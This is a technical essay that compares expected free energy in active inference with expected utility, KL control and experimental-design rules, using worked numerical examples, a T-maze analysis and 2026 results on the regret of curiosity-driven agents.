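Researchers often treat G as a rule for choosing actions, which an agent can follow whatever one makes of its derivations. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025), a paper on microeconomics and active inference, leaves variational free energy aside, assumes exact Bayesian inference and has the agent pick the sequence of actions with the lowest total G. The obvious alternative is expected utility, the standard account of rational choice in economics since von Neumann and Morgenstern's work in 1944. For each plan, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the plan with the highest total.

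### What is left when terms drop out

Because ln C(o) is a utility minus a constant, expected cost is negative expected utility plus that constant. Removing the information gain from G therefore leaves only expected utility, up to sign and a constant.

Removing the ambiguity instead leaves only the risk. Minimizing risk alone is KL control, an engineering method that keeps a system's predicted behavior close to a desired distribution. If all outcomes are equally preferred, every plan has the same expected utility, so plans differ only in information gain. Choosing the plan with the most information gain is the rule that the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 for designing experiments. If the agent can also see the state directly, the information gain becomes the entropy of the predicted states, and the agent favors plans that it expects to lead to varied states.

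The rules disagree about the running example:

| Rule | What it compares | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Expected cost, lower is better | 0.916 | 0.778 | B |
| KL control | Risk, lower is better | 0.223 | 0.105 | B |
| Lindley's design rule | Information gain, higher is better | 0.368 | 0 | A |
| Expected free energy | G, lower is better | 0.548 | 0.778 | A |

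Da Costa and colleagues describe G as subsuming these rules. The description is fair for two of them, because the term each one lacks can vanish without being deleted. Ambiguity is zero when each state always produces the same outcome, and preferences drop out when the agent has none. But when some plans are more informative than others, one gets expected utility from G only by deleting the information gain. Any score made by adding a term to expected utility would subsume it in that sense.

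Friston and colleagues go further in their 2025 paper on artificial reasoning and call the resulting behavior Bayes-optimal in the dual sense of decision theory and experimental design. In the table, B is the best choice under decision theory and A is the best under experimental design, so no choice can be optimal in both senses. G trades the two off, counting one nat of information as equal to one nat of log preference.

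### Three departures from expected utility

Because of that exchange rate, rescaling the preferences can change the choice, which never happens under expected utility. The agent in the example prefers "good" at odds of 4 to 1. Doubling its utilities raises the odds to 16 to 1, but the agent still chooses A, because A's advantage of 0.368 in information is larger than B's advantage of 0.277 in expected utility. Tripling them raises the odds to 64 to 1 and B's advantage to 0.416, so the agent chooses B. The choice changes when C(good) reaches about 0.975.

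A designer who sets C(good) = 0.8 ranks "good" above "bad" and also makes one nat of information worth as much as a rise of 72 percentage points in the chance of "good". Few designers are likely to intend the second effect.

The next departure from expected utility is harder to defend. If the agent can see its state, ambiguity is zero and G is just the risk. Suppose one option gives "good" for certain, and another gives "good" with a probability of 0.8 and "bad" otherwise. If C(good) is 0.8, the gamble matches the preferences exactly and scores 0, while the certain option scores −ln 0.8, or 0.223. The agent minimizes G, so it takes the gamble. An agent that maximizes expected utility and values "good" above "bad" would never make this choice. A fair coin toss between "good" and "bad" also scores exactly 0.223, so the agent is indifferent between the coin toss and a certain "good".

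The other decomposition shows where the gamble gets its advantage. Its expected cost is 0.500, which is worse than 0.223, but G subtracts 0.500 nats because the agent will find out which state it has landed in. The agent therefore gets credit for resolving uncertainty that its own choice created.

The third departure is that expected free energy depends on where the chance comes from. Take two options that both give "good" 80 percent of the time. In the first, chance determines the state, and the outcome shows the agent which state it is in. In the second, the agent knows the state, but the observation is noisy. Both have zero risk. The first has no ambiguity and scores 0, while the second has an ambiguity of 0.500 and scores 0.500. An expected utility maximizer with preferences over outcomes would value the two options equally, because their outcome probabilities are the same.

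If chance determined the state, even an option with a 40 percent chance of "good" would score 0.382 and beat the option with a noisy observation and an 80 percent chance of "good". The modeler often decides whether a coin toss belongs to the state or to the observation. In the discussion of path probabilities, the same kind of decision, to count a sensor's noise as part of the hidden state, changed the agent's choice from A to B.

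### What information is worth

Information gain is related to what economists call the value of information, but they are not the same quantity, although Da Costa and colleagues equate them. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, uses Ronald Howard's 1966 definition, in which the value of information is the reward a decision maker would give up to resolve the uncertainty. For an imperfect signal, it is the expected reward of choosing after seeing the signal minus the expected reward of choosing without it. It therefore depends entirely on the choices that come afterwards.

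If the agent in the example chooses only once, observing A's outcome can't affect any later choice. That information therefore has zero value, and B is the better choice, by 0.6 to 0.5.

When the agent plays two rounds in the same context, it can use the first outcome to choose better in the second. Choosing B twice gives 1.2 expected successes. The agent could instead try A first, then repeat it after "good" and switch to B after "bad". The first round then gives 0.5 expected successes. After a good outcome, the agent believes with probability 0.9 that it is in the first context, and A succeeds with probability 0.82. After a bad one, B succeeds with probability 0.6. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.21. Observing the outcome of A raises the expected successes in the second round from 0.6 to 0.71, so it is worth 0.11 successes, or 0.152 nats at the example's preferences. In G,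 it counts for 0.368 nats.

| Rounds | Expected successes, B every time | Expected successes, best adaptive plan | Best first choice | Worth of A's first outcome for later rounds, in nats | Information gain credited by G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | B | 0 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.21 | A | 0.152 | 0.368 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.929 | A | 0.304 | 0.368 |

The outcome is worth more when more choices remain, but the credit doesn't change. The worth of 0.11 successes in nats rises with the strength of the preferences, and for two rounds it equals the credit when C(good) is about 0.966. G makes an agent too curious below that value and not curious enough above it. With C(good) at 0.98, an agent that scores fixed plans by G takes B both times, although trying A first would give slightly more successes. Under expected utility, C(good) doesn't affect the choice.

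An agent can also have a better G when it knows less, whereas Howard's decision maker can never do worse by learning something before choosing. Suppose an agent with one choice left is told which context it is in. In the first context it picks A, with an expected loss of 0.362, and in the second it picks B, with an expected loss of 0.778. The average is 0.570, which is better than the 0.778 that an uninformed expected utility maximizer faces. But the uninformed agent's best G was 0.548, which is lower and therefore better, because that agent still had something to learn. Wei proves the general point. In an ordinary decision problem with hidden states, the value function is convex in the agent's beliefs, so more certain beliefs are generally worth more. Adding an information gain makes the per-step reward concave, and the agent may then be "distracted" from its task.

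### G as an approximation to the best plan

Wei nevertheless thinks the information gain is useful, and the argument depends on the difference between closed-loop and open-loop planning. A closed-loop planner takes into account that it will see outcomes and revise its beliefs before choosing again, as the adaptive plan above does. If it also maximizes expected reward, its policy is Bayes-optimal, and it explores exactly as much as that goal requires. An open-loop planner chooses its actions as if it would receive no further observations. In the two-round example, its best plan yields 1.2 expected successes, compared with 1.21 for the adaptive plan.

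Standard G is open-loop, since it scores fixed sequences of actions. Wei shows this by rewriting it as a decision problem in which the state is the agent's belief and information gain is an extra reward. This reward roughly compensates for planning that ignores the fact that the agent will learn. On this reading, G is a way to get some of the exploration that a thorough expected utility maximizer would do anyway, using less computation, and is not a deeper principle than expected utility.

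The formal result compares ceilings on how much reward each planner can lose relative to the best policy:

loss of the open-loop planner ≤ a + k R d I / (1 − d)²

loss of the planner that uses G ≤ a + k R d I / (1 − d)² − k I / (1 − d)

Here d is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. R is the largest possible reward, and I is the average information gain per step under the best policy. The constant k measures how much the planners' typical situations differ from the best policy's, and a accounts for the remaining loss from choosing inferior actions.

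The extra term always lowers the ceiling on the loss, but only slightly when future rewards matter a lot. If rewards are no larger than 1, it removes about 11 percent of the term before it when d is 0.9, and about 1 percent when d is 0.99. A lower ceiling also doesn't guarantee a lower loss. Wei assumes, as a plausible condition, that the policy from G does no worse than the open-loop policy on the part of the loss that a covers.

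The most restrictive assumption is that every step yields at least 2 nats of information. A hidden state with two values can never supply more than 0.693 nats in total, so the running example falls far short of this assumption. An agent that met it would have to distinguish between the equivalent of more than seven equally likely possibilities at every step, indefinitely. Wei calls the assumptions conservative and partly made for mathematical convenience. The theorem is best read as an explanation of why an information bonus might help, but the bonus can be far from the right size, as in the numbers above.

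### Sharp preferences and recursive planning

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, study when an agent that minimizes G also maximizes reward. They set its preference distribution over states proportional to exp(βR), where R is the reward of a state. As the parameter β grows, the distribution concentrates on the states with the highest reward.

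In the limit of infinitely sharp preferences, and with exact inference, the sequence of actions with the lowest G also has the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie for the highest expected reward, the one with the lowest G leads to the most varied states while keeping the observations informative. The agent in the example needs far less sharpness, since multiplying its utilities by 2.66 is enough to make it choose B.

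The theorem is correct, but it gives little support to the information term, because the effect of any bounded bonus would disappear in the same limit. For example, an extra 0.368 nats for choosing the option whose name comes first in the alphabet would also stop affecting the agent's choice once its preferences were sharp enough.

When there is more than one decision, choosing the best fixed sequence of actions isn't enough, because the best later action depends on what happens in the meantime. Da Costa and colleagues use the standard criterion of Bellman optimality, under which a rule for choosing actions is optimal if no other rule yields more expected reward from any situation at any time. Backward induction finds such a rule by choosing the best action for every situation at the last step, using those choices to find the best actions at the step before, and so on back to the present.

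The usual active inference scheme passes this test when it plans one decision ahead, but can fail when it plans further. It judges an action by adding up the probabilities of all the sequences that start with it, including those that a sensible agent would never continue once it saw the action's result.

The remedy is a recursive scheme called sophisticated inference, which Friston and co-workers published in 2021. The score of an action is its own immediate G plus the expected score of the best action that could follow it, in each situation that might arise:

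G(action now) = G of the next step + average of [lowest G among the actions available after that]

With sharp preferences, recursive planning is backward induction, and Da Costa and colleagues prove that it is Bellman optimal over any finite number of steps. In the two-round example, a planner that ranks fixed sequences under very sharp preferences picks B twice, while the recursive planner chooses to try A and stay with it only after a good outcome.

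Recursive planning takes a lot of computation because the planner has to consider every result that could follow every action, and then the successors of each result. Other attempts to handle these branches include *Branching Time Active Inference* and a version based on dynamic programming, which *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* describes alongside sophisticated inference. Da Costa and colleagues predict that the recursive scheme will vastly outperform the standard one on most reward tasks. They add that the published version uses approximate inference, so the guarantee holds only to the extent that the approximation is accurate. The Reactivity Maze results reported earlier are consistent with their prediction.

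Wei points out a new problem with the recursive score. A planner that predicts its own learning already counts the rewards that learning will bring. Sophisticated inference still adds the information gain, so it rewards useful information twice and useless information once. With C(good) at 0.8, it would take A in the last round whenever its belief was even, just as the standard agent does. Wei concludes that the recursive version no longer approximates the Bayes-optimal policy. It equals that policy with an extra reward for information, which the designer has to keep small.

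### The T-maze

In 2015, Friston and co-workers compared G with KL control and expected utility in a simulated T-maze. The maze is a good test because an agent does well only if it uses a move to gather information. The numbers in the running example are enough to see what each rule does.

An agent starts at the junction of two arms and can make two moves. Each arm is equally likely at the start to be the correct one. The correct arm gives food 90 percent of the time and the wrong one 10 percent, and an agent that enters an arm stays there. A cue in a third location shows which arm is correct. Finding food has a utility of 2, finding none in an arm has a utility of −2, and every other outcome has a utility of 0.

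If the agent compares fixed sequences of moves, going straight to an arm and visiting the cue before entering an arm chosen in advance both have an expected utility of zero, so expected utility can't separate the two plans. KL control can't either, because its score differs from expected utility only by the entropy of the outcomes, which is 1.386 nats over two moves for both plans. Under G, the cue supplies 0.693 nats of information and a first look at an arm only 0.368. The standard sum over steps gives 1.061 nats for the plan that visits the cue and 0.736 for the plan that goes straight to an arm and stays there. The agent therefore visits the cue, scores its options again and enters the correct arm.

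(The best plan of all under the standard sum is to visit the cue and then stay there, because the formula counts the same information twice. The mistake does no harm here. After the first look there is nothing left to learn, and the agent moves on.)

G does better than expected utility in this comparison, as it did in the 2026 T-maze experiments described earlier, but the expected utility maximizer here may only rank fixed sequences of actions. That excludes the plan "look at the cue, then go where it points", which has an expected utility of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6, against zero for guessing. An ordinary expected utility maximizer, which takes its future observations into account when planning, visits the cue without any bonus for curiosity. The T-maze shows that G can compensate for open-loop planning, which is Wei's point, but it doesn't show that expected utility is the wrong goal.

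### Does the agent stop losing?

Learning theorists judge a decision rule by its regret, the total reward it loses over time compared with an agent that always knew the best choice. If regret grows in proportion to time, the agent keeps making the same mistakes. If it grows more slowly, say with the square root of time, the average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. Two papers from 2026 work out the regret of agents that use an information gain, and their results seem at first to conflict.

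Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, study an agent that chooses where to measure next in order to find the best setting of an unknown function or identify the parameters of a system. The agent maximizes β × information gain minus expected cost, where β is now a weight on curiosity. They prove that the agent's beliefs converge on the truth, and that its regret stays within a bound, if β is always at least the ratio of expected cost to information gain for some available measurement. Making β larger than necessary raises the bound.

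Their experiments are consistent with this. In a one-dimensional search problem, the smallest sufficient weight on curiosity gave the lowest regret, and larger weights wasted measurements. When simulated sensors tracked a chemical plume, the agent needed more curiosity where the readings gave little information about the unknown quantity, but too much made the estimates worse.

In the running example, if a bad outcome has a loss of 1.386 and a good outcome has none, the ratio for option A at the start is 0.693 / 0.368. The condition therefore requires β to be at least 1.9, but G fixes it at 1. The minimum β is 1.7 after one good outcome, 7.3 after two, and about 58 after three. The ratio rises without limit because the information left to gain about the context approaches zero while A still fails one time in ten. No constant weight satisfies the condition when even the best option sometimes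 gives a bad outcome. Li and colleagues suggest that designers start with a high weight and lower it as the agent's confidence grows, which is the reverse of what the condition requires here.

Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, reach the general version of this conclusion for agents that learn over repeated episodes how their actions change the world. They find that the regret of standard active inference grows in proportion to time, for three separate reasons.

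An agent that samples its actions from a softmax keeps a fixed minimum probability for every action, however much it has learned. If the agent in the example knew for certain that it was in the first context, G would be 0.362 for A and 0.778 for B, and it would still choose B 40 percent of the time. Each choice of B lowers the expected number of successes by 0.3, which adds up to about 119 fewer successes in a thousand rounds.

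Another is the information gain about states, which makes regret keep growing even if the agent knows both the transition probabilities and the rewards. When the agent can see its state, this term is the entropy of its future state, which never falls to zero if the world is random, so the problem in the 80 percent gamble recurs in every episode.

The last reason concerns novelty, the information gain about the model's parameters, and it applies even to an agent that always takes the action with the best score. An agent needs some bonus for actions it has rarely tried, because a few unlucky results can make the best action look bad. The bonus should be about as large as the likely error in the agent's estimate, which shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of tries. Novelty shrinks faster, roughly as one over the number of tries. In the earlier example of an option with an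 unknown chance of success, 18 tries cut the novelty to about an eighth, while the standard deviation of the agent's belief about that chance falls only from 0.29 to 0.11. Kandemir and Çelikok construct a small problem in which the agent has a probability of at least 1 in 24 of permanently giving up on the best action.

So no constant factor can convert nats into reward. Their fix takes the square root of the novelty, multiplies it by the range of values at stake and a slowly growing factor, and drops the information gain about states. The modified agent's regret grows only with the square root of time. The two papers are compatible because Li and colleagues allow β to change over time, and the fix amounts to a weight on novelty that rises as the agent gathers data.

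Even after the repair, information gain is no better than established methods when the reward is fixed. Bayes-UCBVI, a reinforcement learning algorithm whose bonus depends on the value at stake, has a tighter guarantee. The repaired agent has the advantage when an adversary sets new goals based on the agent's data. Novelty doesn't depend on the goal, so the repaired agent has explored enough for any goal the adversary sets, while Bayes-UCBVI can get stuck avoiding good actions. An agent that sets its own goals as it learns is in a similar position. This is an argument for curiosity, but for a version whose terms and weights both differ from those of G.

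### How defenders reply

One reply is that preferences in active inference are targets, not utilities. An agent with C(good) = 0.8 wants "good" 80 percent of the time, so a gamble that gives "good" with 80 percent probability matches its preference exactly. Wei notes that matching a distribution this way can help agents explore and adapt, and suits some goals. For example, an animal wants a mixture of food and water, and wouldn't be better off always getting whichever it likes more.

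This explains one of the three departures. It doesn't explain the choice of A over B, because B's outcomes are closer to the target, and KL control, which only matches targets, picks B. It also doesn't explain the two 80 percent lotteries, which match the target equally well. Nor does it fit well with how researchers choose the preference values. In the 2025 simulations by Friston and colleagues, where a player must work out which colored ball is correct, the preferences for no feedback, "correct" and "incorrect" are 0, 2 and −6 on a logarithmic scale. If these values are treated as targets, the player should be correct 88 percent of the time and get no feedback 12 percent of the time. A player that was right on every move would miss this target by 0.127 nats. It's unlikely that anyone intended this, and the paper describes the values simply as making correct feedback preferred and incorrect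 feedback aversive.

A second reply is to accept that preferences can work like utilities and to sharpen them. This shrinks the problem. With C(good) at 0.99, the agent in the single-round example correctly chooses B. With visible states, certainty scores 0.010 and a 98 percent chance of "good" scores 0.004, so the agent still prefers the gamble but loses little by taking it. However, sharpening weakens curiosity everywhere, including where curiosity is useful. With two rounds to play, the same agent chooses B first and misses the better plan.

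The most persuasive reply is that curiosity helps an agent that doesn't know how the world works. Da Costa and colleagues observe that gathering information usually brings more reward in the long run than acting greedily on imperfect knowledge. They also cite evidence that people explore deliberately and keep their options open, even when the task is to maximize reward. On that view, one would choose between G and expected utility as theories of human behavior by fitting both to data, and departures from expected utility may count in G's favor. Testing this would require experiments that target those departures, such as offering people a choice between a certain success and an 80 percent chance of one.

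Friston and colleagues tested the value of curiosity in the ball game, where the player starts with 81 possible rules. Over 64 games, adding information gain about the rules and about the model's parameters cut the average time to discovery from 28.5 trials to 19.4. In one game the player committed to a wrong rule after six trials. The player's score tended to drift down before the player discovered the rule, because there are more wrong answers than right ones and both are informative.

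This is decent evidence that seeking information speeds up learning. It doesn't test the trade-off that G makes, because the researchers switch on the player's preference for being correct only after it settles on a rule. Before that it follows Lindley's rule, and afterwards it mostly pursues reward, so the relative weight of information and reward hardly matters. In a game where the player already knew the rule, it looked at the two relevant balls, gave the correct answer, and then looked at the irrelevant third ball while repeating that answer. Looking at it did not prevent a correct answer. If it had, G would have had to weigh that loss against knowledge of no further use.
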